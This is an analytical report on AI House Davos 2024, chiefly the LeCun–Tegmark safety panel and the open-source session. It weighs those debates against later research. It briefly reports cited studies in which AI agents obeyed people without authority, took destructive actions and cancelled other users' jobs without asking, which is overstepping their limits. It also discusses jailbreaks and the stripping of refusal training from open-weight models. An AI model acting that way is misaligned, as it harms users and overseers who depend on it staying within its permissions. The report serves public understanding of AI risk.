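# AI House Davos 2024: what its first edition debated about frontier AI risk

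## What AI House Davos was and who spoke there in 2024

AI House Davos is a venue for talks and meetings about artificial intelligence. It opens for a week each January in the Swiss mountain town of Davos, during the World Economic Forum (WEF)'s annual meeting of political and business leaders. The first edition ran from 15 to 19 January 2024 in a chalet-style building on the town's main street. Six organisations started AI House, and the WEF was not one of them. It returned in 2025, according to HPE's *Davos, Switzerland* (2025), and in 2026, according to TUM's *Desining AI*.

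The speakers announced for 2024 included several prominent public voices on AI risk, who disagreed with each other. The programme listed Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI. It also listed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shares many of Tegmark's worries; Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; and Gary Marcus of New York University, a persistent critic of the technology behind chatbots.

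### The Promenade and the six initiators

The WEF's own sessions take place in the Davos congress centre. Euronews (2024) expected more than 100 governments and the Forum's 1,000 partner companies to attend in 2024. Along the nearby Promenade, companies take over shops for the week to hold meetings and events. A Washington Post report carried by IOL describes the shopfronts as a fair guide to fashion in technology, with ads for Web3 and crypto in earlier years and for AI in 2024. News companies had houses too, including one where Axios (2024) ran a week of live interviews and another that Bloomberg opened at Promenade 115. AI House was at number 68, about 750 metres from the congress centre, and DW's *Can you really trust AI?* (2024) counted it among the most sought-after addresses of the week.

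The first announcement, Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos*, promised "an independent platform" on neutral ground and named five initiators: Merantix, the ETH AI Center, Swisscom, the University of Tokyo's Institute for AI and Beyond, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The Emirati technology group G42 joined as the sixth. AI House is a non-profit, but calling it independent is generous, because HPE has called it "a sponsored activation" and the organisers invited outside companies to host a breakfast, show a product or sponsor a cocktail reception.

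None of the six published a commercial motive, but most of the motives are easy to guess. HPE sells the servers and supercomputers on which other companies train AI models. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives dialogue and buzz on key AI themes* (2024) lists six sessions that the company led. One was a talk by its vice president Evan Sparks, who warned of an AI "monoculture" and wanted the technology needed to build AI to be easier to get. That view is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells such technology. According to G42's *AI House Davos*, G42 hosted three panels and three roundtables. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was on one panel, and executives from its affiliates M42 and Bayanat were on the other two. The roundtables covered finance, data sovereignty and geospatial services.

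Merantix rents space to AI companies on a campus in Berlin and builds AI systems for small and medium-sized firms. The campus has 80 resident companies, according to Merantix's *A community that accelerates AI's forward progress*. Merantix co-founder Rasmus Rothe said that AI needed a community of investors, startups, academics and regulators, roughly the same groups his business depends on. Laure Willemin promised "trusted AI solutions" on behalf of Swisscom, the Swiss telecoms company, and the agenda lists her name beside four sessions.

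ETH Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* asks donors to fund research fellowships at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, one of the two university institutes. The Swiss AI Initiative, launched a month before Davos, had its own panel on the Thursday. ETH also helped found the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to give more researchers access to supercomputers. Greater Zurich Area reported that the network's founders presented it in Davos that week. The Tokyo institute hosted a panel on higher education. Its director, Masami Hagiya, cited a session on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries' joint effort on AI governance, as typical of what the house was for.

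How much the funding should worry a reader depends on the session. LeCun and Tegmark would have disagreed whoever paid for theirs. Organisers had more influence over the roundtables. Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos* states that journalists' invitations to these were at the session organiser's discretion.

### The programme

The daily themes were "State of AI" on Monday, "AI Opportunities & Risks" on Tuesday, "AI Applications" on Wednesday, "The Next Frontier" on Thursday and "Review & Outlook" on Friday. The online agenda of AI House Davos has 78 entries, including meals, receptions and a late-night party. For comparison, Nover's *AI takes center stage at Davos* reported more than thirty scheduled AI events at the 2024 WEF summit.

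Judging by their titles, 14 of the 78 entries (18 per cent) were about safety, regulation, open source or standards. Another five are arguable (trust, transparency, AI in armed conflict, geopolitics and European sovereignty), and would bring the share to about a quarter. Most of the rest concerned business and applications. Wednesday was the fullest day, with 28 entries on subjects such as procurement, factories, hospitals, construction and recruitment. Only two were about governance. Thursday had an investors' lunch, a venture capital reception and a roundtable on building a "technical moat" against competitors.

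Ten of the 14 risk sessions took place on Tuesday 16 January, and some overlapped. At 2 pm, the Hiroshima panel coincided with Russell's roundtable on red lines (uses or behaviours of AI to forbid outright) and a roundtable on regulation as a competitive advantage. The table lists all 14 sessions. The roundtables were held in partner rooms and the other sessions on the main stage.

| Date | Session | Announced speakers |
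|---|---|---|
| 15 Jan | AI Governance, Standardisation and Certification | Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Franziska Weindauer, Laure Willemin, Sebastian Hallensleben, Sergio Mujica |
| 15 Jan | Trustworthy AI Label for end-users (roundtable) | Nicolas Zahn |
| 16 Jan | UN AI Governance Breakfast | Amandeep Gill, Andreas Krause, Marietje Schaake |
| 16 Jan | Launch of a Pilot Gen AI Redteaming network | Florian Tramèr, Alexandre Fasel, Cathrin Hinkel, Ericson Chan, Laure Willemin, Sebastian Hallensleben |
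| 16 Jan | Towards International AI Regulation | Kai Zenner, Miriam Vogel, Philipp Hacker, Ramayya Krishnan, Rasmus Rothe |
| 16 Jan | AI Risk Assessment (roundtable) | David Rosenthal, Rolf Auf der Maur, Tina Willibald |
| 16 Jan | AI Safety Unplugged | Yann LeCun, Max Tegmark, David Haber, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Reed Albergotti |
| 16 Jan | The Impact of AI Regulation in the US and EU (roundtable) | Kai Zenner, Miriam Vogel, Brent Mittelstadt and six others |
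| 16 Jan | Open Source: Bridging Innovation & Safety (lunch) | Yann LeCun, Neil Lawrence, Bernhard Schölkopf, Jessica Montgomery |
| 16 Jan | AI Governance and Safety: G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Anna Makanju, Amandeep Gill, Arisa Ema, Christoph Winterhalter, Yoichi Iida |
| 16 Jan | AI systems, Red Lines, and Value Alignment (roundtable) | Stuart Russell, Kay Firth-Butterfield |
| 16 Jan | AI Regulation as a regional moat (roundtable) | none listed |
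| 17 Jan | AI Governance in Companies (breakfast roundtable) | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Lilian Edwards, Christopher Padilla and ten others |
| 17 Jan | Standards and AI Safety Audits (roundtable) | Gary Marcus, Kai Zenner, Apostol Vassilev and six others |

OpenAI's announced speakers were Anna Makanju, who ran its policy work, and Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer. Sam Altman, the company's head and one of the most sought-after people in Davos that week, is not on the agenda. Outside the risk sessions, the better-known names came mostly from politics and business. They included the former British prime minister Theresa May, the German finance minister Christian Lindner and IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna.

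### What people had in mind in January 2024

ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made this technology famous, was almost 14 months old. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to predict and produce language. At another Davos event that week, LeCun described the training as removing the last word from a piece of text and adjusting a very large neural network until it predicts the missing word well. He added that the real procedure is more complicated. A model trained this way can write by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting the next one from the longer text. Researchers call such a model autoregressive, and much of what LeCun said about safety depended on that property.

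Two other terms came up all week, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "frontier AI". AGI usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, but speakers used the term in different ways, and some of their disagreements about when AGI would arrive may have been partly about its definition. The British government did much to popularize "frontier AI", which it defined, in a passage quoted by Wright Hassall, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Because that standard rises as models improve, a frontier model of January 2024 is well behind the frontier now.

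Governments had only just begun to act together on AI. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending recognised "a shared consensus" on the opportunities and risks of AI. In December, negotiators in Brussels had reached a political deal on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, but the EU had not yet adopted it. The WEF made AI one of the four themes of its own meeting (World Economic Forum, 2024).

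Most of the worry in Davos was about the near future. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), published five days before AI House opened, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years, based on a survey of more than 1,400 experts and leaders the previous September. The category covers false information of every sort, though journalists often reported the result as a finding about AI. The Forum did name AI as a driver of false information and pointed to the elections due in several large economies. The survey listed the adverse effects of AI itself separately, and these ranked fairly low over two years, according to Insurance Business' *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns*. They were more prominent among the Forum's ten-year concerns.

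Jobs were the other main concern, because the International Monetary Fund had just estimated that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of them worldwide. Christopher Padilla of IBM, who was also on the AI House agenda, told the Washington Post that the conversation had been "gee whiz" a year earlier and had now turned to risks and trust. In the same article, the newspaper reported much less interest in the idea that AI might end humanity, which it called a far-off fear, so Tegmark and Russell were arguing against the prevailing mood in Davos.

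### Other events of the same week

LeCun spoke at at least four events in Davos, and his remarks are easily attributed to the wrong one. One event was the WEF's own panel, "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models", with Ng, Kai-Fu Lee, Daphne Koller and Aidan Gomez, moderated by Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*. LeCun's explanation of training comes from that panel, as does a calculation he liked. He said the biggest LLMs had learned from about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, at about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of a little over 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times more. He concluded that text alone would not be enough and that AI needed new designs able to learn from video. The WEF made its transcript with speech recognition, which rendered the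 child's 10¹⁵ bytes as "ten to 15 bytes", so quotations from it need some care.

A second event is even easier to confuse with AI House because LeCun and Tegmark were both there. On 17 January, the day after they were due to share the AI House stage, Tegmark moderated a discussion between LeCun, Russell, Daniela Rus of MIT and Connor Leahy at a summit run by Imagination in Action. HackerNoon's *Deep Learning is Rubbish* describes a third event, hosted by the *Financial Times*, where LeCun debated the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

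A company called Ahura AI ran a separate venue, the "Ahura AI House", at Promenade 118. It offered executive coaching, a masterclass on marketing and a lounge for AI and blockchain, and had no connection to the six initiators of AI House Davos. The two are easy to confuse, since Ahura AI's *WELCOME TO DAVOS 2024* shares a whole sentence, about the "urgent need for a global discussion", with the first announcement of AI House Davos.

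The 2025 edition can also be confused with the first, because LeCun and Neil Lawrence spoke on its open-source AI panel and had been billed for the open-source lunch in 2024. The University of Cambridge's *AI House Davos* dates the panel to 20 January 2025.

### How good the record is

The agenda is the fullest surviving document, but it shows only who was due to speak. It gives names without roles, so Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, is listed among the safety panellists though he was probably the moderator. The agenda's entry for the geopolitics panel omits the two moderators named in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *A pivotal session at AI House Davos 2024* (2024). Times also changed. The agenda puts the launch of the computing network at 14:15, while Cyber Valley gave 13:40.

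Recordings are better evidence where they exist. HPE linked to videos of most of the sessions it led, the Geneva institute said its panel would be recorded, and a recording of the safety panel is on YouTube. The roundtables in the partner rooms are much harder to follow, because most have little more than a title and a list of names.

The other sources are mainly company publicity. Most of what is known about the audit roundtable comes from LatticeFlow (2024), which led the session and sells tools for testing AI models. It lists Andreas Krause of ETH, whom it describes as one of its own, as a participant, but the agenda does not mention him for that session. The main written account of the safety panel is Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged*. Lakera sells security for AI applications, and its chief executive, David Haber, was on the panel. Lakera (2024) had announced beforehand that he would "lead"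 it. The summary gives useful direct quotations from all four panellists, but it mistakenly calls LeCun's autoregressive LLMs "autoaggressive". It ends with Haber's argument that people should talk more about risks that are already certain, which are the kind his company is paid to address.

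## The panel on AI safety with Yann LeCun and Max Tegmark

"AI Safety Unplugged: Navigating the Risks Without the Hype" had a 40-minute slot on the main stage late on the Tuesday morning. The panellists were LeCun, Tegmark, David Haber of Lakera, and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Reed Albergotti of Semafor moderated. Lakera's influence on the event went beyond Haber's place on the panel. Beforehand, the company described the panellists as experts it had invited and promised "a pragmatic approach" to adopting AI. The planned topics were AGI, AI agents, the security of generative AI, and governance.

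Albergotti covered his own panel for Semafor in a few sentences. LeCun and Tegmark had been arguing on X, and he found them more cordial in person and "possibly a bit more productive". Tegmark told the audience that people who knew only their Twitter exchanges probably had no idea how much the two agreed on. Albergotti added in brackets that they mostly disagree. Nearly everything else on record comes from Lakera, which chose the quotations in its summary.

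### How far off human-level AI is

LeCun told the audience that AI was "nowhere near human-level intelligence" and still lacked some very basic things. Then 63, he said he would be happy to get "something as smart as a cat" by the end of his career.

LeCun often used the cat as a comparison. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture ten weeks later, LeCun (2024) listed it with a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table at the first attempt and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, none of whom a machine could match. He thought AI lacked a working model of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and the ability to plan at several levels at once. His example of such planning was a trip from his New York office to Paris. The traveller first decides to get to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to walk down to the street, and each decision sets the goal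 for the next.

The same slides list what LLMs were bad at, including reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. Much of that list is now out of date. LLM agents routinely use such tools, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that OpenAI obtained with many agents working together. LeCun's doubts about how well LLMs can deal with the physical world have held up better.

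LeCun's timetable has changed too. At Davos a year later, he expected better systems to replace LLMs within three to five years, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025). By July 2025, he thought human-level AI was possible in five to ten years, though probably with a different design, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That is much more ambitious than his earlier hope for AI as smart as a cat, though that remark may have been more of a joke than a forecast.

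LeCun returned to AI House in January 2026 and again argued that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence. He had left Meta two months earlier to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which hopes to learn models of the world from video, so his doubts about LLMs now also helped promote his company. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as saying that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy". They could pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere.

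Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has good reason to promote LLMs, agreed that week that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. But he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, with perhaps one or two more breakthroughs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told another Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. LeCun has since conceded that LLMs are superhuman at translation and some coding, speaking at the VivaTech fair in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, but he still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. That narrower claim remains unresolved, and it is getting harder to test because the leading models no longer learn from text alone.

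### Whether anyone can make a language model safe

LeCun also called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and said that no amount of fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes a model's behaviour, would change that. "You can always jailbreak them," he added, meaning that someone can always find an input that makes the model do what its safety training was meant to prevent.

Lakera's summary gives the claim without an argument, but LeCun had given reasons elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reports his view that LLMs are unsafe because they respond correctly only when they have had the right training data. Even if a developer trains a model on a great many prompts, an attacker can look for one that the developer never thought of.

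His better-known argument comes from his other talks, including the Harvard lecture, and no account places it at AI House. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk, independently of the others, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is still correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

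With e = 0.01, the probability is about 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.007 after 500. Better training reduces e, but for any fixed e above zero the probability still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that the problem was not fixable without "a major redesign".

The algebra is right, so critics have challenged the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate e is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Dropping the last assumption changes the result most. Suppose a text that has gone wrong has probability r of getting back on track at each token. In a long answer, the chance of being on track at any given point then settles near r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and, for illustration, r = 0.1, that is about 0.91, even at the 500th token. The model will have made mistakes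 along the way, but for many purposes only the end result matters. Miranda offers recovery as a hypothesis to test, especially for models paired with a program that checks their work.

Another reply is that most tokens are easy to get right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies which found that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context. If 45 tokens in a 500-token answer each have a 1 per cent chance of error, and the rest are nearly certain to be right, the whole answer will be right about 64 per cent of the time. The paper also describes asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This raised scores on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, because wrong attempts tended to go wrong in different ways. It does not help when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake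 every time. The paper calls its account "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one test.

The best direct evidence is mixed for both sides. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best of these fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. So errors are not independent, but here the dependence reduces accuracy more than LeCun's formula predicts.

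Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. It still writes one token at a time, which is evidence against the need for a major redesign. Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can finish at a given accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, one of about 693. Small gains in reliability therefore allow much longer tasks.

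LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). He still told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive models were "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Others share part of this concern. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats an early mistake as one the model cannot undo by itself, and proposes a way to correct whole segments of text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that accumulated errors are only part of the problem, since these models may also be unable to plan ahead.

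The argument has therefore failed as a general proof that LLMs cannot produce long correct answers. It also has little bearing on jailbreaks, because the formula describes a model that makes errors by accident, whereas a jailbreak requires someone trying to cause harm. A model could add 2,000 numbers correctly and still comply with a hostile prompt.

LeCun's prediction about jailbreaks looks good so far. Developers have made models harder to misuse, but as of December 2026 none has shown that its model resists every attack. Agents have widened the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave, and recorded them obeying people without authority and taking destructive actions. Still, "always" is a strong word, because a run of successful attacks does not prove that a defence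 is impossible.

LeCun was relaxed about all this. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about his views, notes that he agrees with many safety researchers that autoregressive models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. His view depends on the models staying weak. Someone who expects them to become powerful can accept everything LeCun said about jailbreaks and conclude that companies should deploy them more slowly and give them less access to other systems. This may be some of the common ground Tegmark had in mind. Since 2024, LLMs have gone from mostly answering questions to running code and acting on people's behalf, so the cautious conclusion is now the stronger one.

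LeCun's remedy is an AI that plans with a world model, which he describes as a system that predicts what will follow from an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). The AI would search for actions that achieve its task and satisfy fixed "guardrail" objectives, an approach he calls safety by design. The idea is attractive, but a guardrail can rule out only the harms that someone has specified and the world model predicts, and it is hard both to specify harms and to predict them.

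### Tegmark's "year of fakes"

Tegmark is best known for warning that humanity could lose control of AI, but Lakera's summary quotes him on deepfakes and on open source, which he thought need not be all or nothing. Those quotations may reflect Lakera's selection more than what he spent his time discussing.

"This is going to be the year of fakes," he said, with more than four billion people heading into elections. Before the month was out, robocalls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden's voice, a case mentioned in Stanford HAI's *Davos 2024* (2024). The widespread deception that many people feared did not follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make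 without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this, and their list could not include fakes that nobody caught. But *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which studied Taiwan and India, also describes the deceptive use of AI in 2024 as more limited than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

Later elections have had many fakes, but most didn't reach many people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) found that 5.9 per cent of election-related images were deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were rarer but got more engagement. In the United States, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most state laws on the subject require campaigns only to disclose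 their use of AI. Many apparently don't, since *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes rising use and non-disclosure. It also cites research suggesting that deepfakes erode trust in elections and the media more than they change what voters think of a candidate.

Tegmark was right that fakes would spread, but his date of 2024 was too early, and he seems to have overrated their power to deceive. There is less evidence about a slow loss of trust, which is harder to measure than a swung election.

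### Weak tests and an "Internet of Agents"

Goldfarb-Tarrant said the biggest difficulty for companies using AI was the lack of a good evaluation method combined with "extreme scale", which spreads biases and turns rare events into regular ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests. A test with 10,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 such answers daily. LeCun made the related point that no single test can measure intelligence because different systems have different skills. Other sessions that week proposed audits, which also require a good evaluation method.

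Looking further ahead, Haber predicted an "Internet of Agents", in which AI agents would deal with each other to complete transactions that people used to handle. He said the connections between these agents would quickly amplify existing risks. This was mostly speculation in January 2024, but researchers can now test it.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. With Anthropic's Mythos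 Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For two weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

Much of the trouble arose because no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Each agent did its own piece, fewer teams tested the finished program on real data, and those that found a problem were less likely to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

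The study supports Goldfarb-Tarrant at least as much as Haber. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A company that had tested the model alone, or tested a team only on news, would have had no warning about sepsis. The study is limited in that all the models were Anthropic's, the tasks were designed to force a conflict, and diffusion of responsibility explained the news results less well.

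The agents in that study also shared one goal, whereas Haber was talking about agents that deal with each other on behalf of different people. Paliskara and colleagues came closer to this by giving each user a separate agent and making the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everybody. With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single coordinator. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

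Agents can also fail together without any contact. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

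Haber was therefore right that connecting agents creates new ways to fail. Most of this evidence is about poor coordination, whereas he was mainly worried about cyberattacks. Srinivasan and colleagues provide some support for that worry too, citing earlier work in which teams of agents exploited unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

Haber's plea to put "the 100% certain risks" first is weaker, because a small chance of a very large harm can matter more than a certain nuisance. His own best contribution to the panel was a forecast about the risks of connected agents. If people had waited until those risks were certain, they would have started working on them about two years later.

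### How marginal the subject was

James Landay, vice director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sat on a dozen panels in Davos that week, and the agenda of AI House Davos lists him for two. He told Stanford HAI that he had heard fewer conversations about superhuman or sentient AI running amok than the year before. He wanted more attention to current harms, which he called the four Ds: deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination and the displacement of jobs.

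LatticeFlow, by contrast, called AI safety a central theme of the whole Davos meeting, though it had a commercial interest in saying so because it sold testing tools. In Davos, "safety" also often meant checking that a product worked before a company relied on it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, made the opposite complaint to Landay's. He thought AI deserved to be the talk of Davos, but that hardly anyone there seemed to notice or care about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In his view, this was typical of a meeting that ignores whatever does not affect its guests' business. Mowshowitz was judging from San Francisco, but Landay's account from Davos gives little reason to doubt that the subject rarely came up.

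## The session on open-source AI

LeCun was due back on the same stage 35 minutes after the safety panel ended, for a lunch called "Open Source: Bridging Innovation & Safety". The other speakers were to be two professors of machine learning, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Bernhard Schölkopf of ETH and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jessica Montgomery, director of the Cambridge programme AI@Cam, was to moderate. In the announcement published by Cyber Valley, the organisers asked how open-source development could "enable innovation without enabling harm" and mentioned concerns about the spread of "powerful dual-use technologies", which have both peaceful and hostile uses.

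No recording or write-up of the lunch has surfaced. LeCun's views are easy to reconstruct because he defended open source at least twice more in Davos that week. There is no similar record for Lawrence or Schölkopf. The closest is from a year later, when the University of Cambridge described an AI House panel with Lawrence and Montgomery and presented open source partly as a way to reduce the risks of concentrated power.

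### What a company releases

An LLM's weights, also called its parameters, are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how they fit together and enough hardware can run the model. A developer may also publish the training code and data, which help outsiders check how the model was made or build a similar one. A licence sets out what users may legally do with these materials.

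Companies often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights and a licence. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *AI #48: The Talk of Davos* made this complaint about Llama, Meta's family of LLMs, which did not meet the established definition of open-source software. Clegg (2024), writing as Meta's head of global affairs, said in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* that Llama 2 was free "to most people". The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected Meta's biggest rivals and almost nobody else.

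The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. The Linux Foundation instead grades releases as open models, open tooling or open science, according to WeAreDevelopers. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for Llama and most of the other models in this debate.

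The safety argument is mainly about the weights, because a developer cannot get them back once other people have downloaded them. When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs itself, it can change the model for every user at once. With an open-weight model, it can only offer a corrected version, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one.

The developer's safeguards don't restrict people who hold the weights either. A company that runs its own model can filter prompts and answers, keep records and close accounts, but only on its own servers. The model's trained refusal of harmful requests does come with the weights, but further training can remove it. Researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL also used further training to turn Llama 2 into Meditron, a medical model that Clegg cited as a success for openness. It is hard to see how a company could let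 strangers retrain its model for medicine but not for fraud.

### The case for openness

LeCun gave his fullest defence of open-source AI on the WEF's own panel. According to *WEF Panel*, the transcript by its moderator, Thompson, he argued that basic common platforms, such as the software that runs the internet, tend to become open source because this makes them safer and speeds up progress. He said AI had advanced quickly because researchers published their results and code, and that OpenAI had itself relied on tools and designs others had shared.

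Thompson asked LeCun whether he would still release the weights of a future "Llama 200" if people used it to build irresistible sexbots. LeCun replied that people in different countries would disagree about what an AI should be allowed to do. He said people would soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, so a handful of companies on the American West Coast should not control them. He wanted open base models that groups could adapt to their own languages and values, and compared this to having a diverse press. Chan (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, described the answer as "taking the high road". LeCun also avoided the question, since he never said at what point he would stop releasing weights.

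Still, this is LeCun's best argument, because it does not require open models to be harmless. It also explains why he thought competition between closed companies would not be enough. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that AI platforms cost so much to train that most groups will never build their own, so they need one they can modify. But that is a reason to have some good open models, not to release every model. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug-discovery company Insitro, made this point on the panel, and LeCun agreed.

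Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for open AI models than for ordinary open-source software. Clegg wrote that thousands of outside developers would find weaknesses that a company's own staff might miss, and Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness and transparency "essential ingredients" of safety and accountability. This is largely right for research, since some experiments require the weights. Someone who finds a bug in ordinary open-source software can usually fix it. But if LeCun was right that people can always jailbreak an LLM, many of the weaknesses that outsiders find in a model will have no complete fix, and attackers can read about them too.

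On concentration of power, Kai-Fu Lee, whose Chinese company 01.AI released open models, said that without such models, students, professors and hobbyists would have to build on one or two companies' platforms. Others doubted that open models would change much. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, pointed out that they still run on chips and cloud services from very few suppliers. He told Robertson (2024), in *The looming AI monopolies*, that a cloud company with its own AI could favour it over an open rival. Open models can therefore loosen a few companies' control over AI's output while leaving those companies in control of the computers it needs.

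Andrew Ng supported openness but disagreed with LeCun's view that infrastructure naturally tends to become open. He noted that chip designs are closed, and thought that how open AI became would depend on what people persuaded governments to do. He worried about who was persuading them, and in a letter to his readers, *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (Ng, 2024), he accused big companies of seeking "anti-competitive AI regulations in the name of safety". He wrote that they would ask whether people didn't want to know if open models were safe, and then propose testing, reporting and perhaps licensing rules that small developers could not afford.

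Ng named no companies in the letter. On the panel he said he could "almost feel" the lobbying money in Washington, which is weak evidence of how much there was. The motive he described is plausible, but a company can have a selfish reason for proposing a sensible test. Meta's motives were also mixed. Clegg said openness served the company's interests, and Laurens van der Maaten, one of its researchers, later called the Llama releases a strategy and "not altruism", according to Newcomer's *Android Moment of Open Source AI* (2024). Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses much less by giving away a model than a company that sells access to one would.

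### Misuse and marginal risk

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, told another WEF session that AI would become cheap and available to everybody, "potentially in open source", and that this would be "massively destabilising". He said that useful technologies had always spread to good and bad people alike, and that governments had to plan for it. He was not exactly calling for companies to keep their weights secret.

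LeCun accepted that "the bad guys" would get hold of open models. On the same podcast, he argued that research should keep advancing so that defenders had better AI than attackers, whereas regulation would slow it and let the attackers catch up. He mentioned Meta's use of AI against disinformation and terrorist propaganda. This example favours his argument because Meta runs the platforms and can delete what it finds. A hospital with old software and no security team is in a much worse position. Open release also makes it harder for defenders to have better AI, because if companies release their best models, attackers have them too. Defenders then need some other advantage, such as more computing power or a chance to repair their systems before the release.

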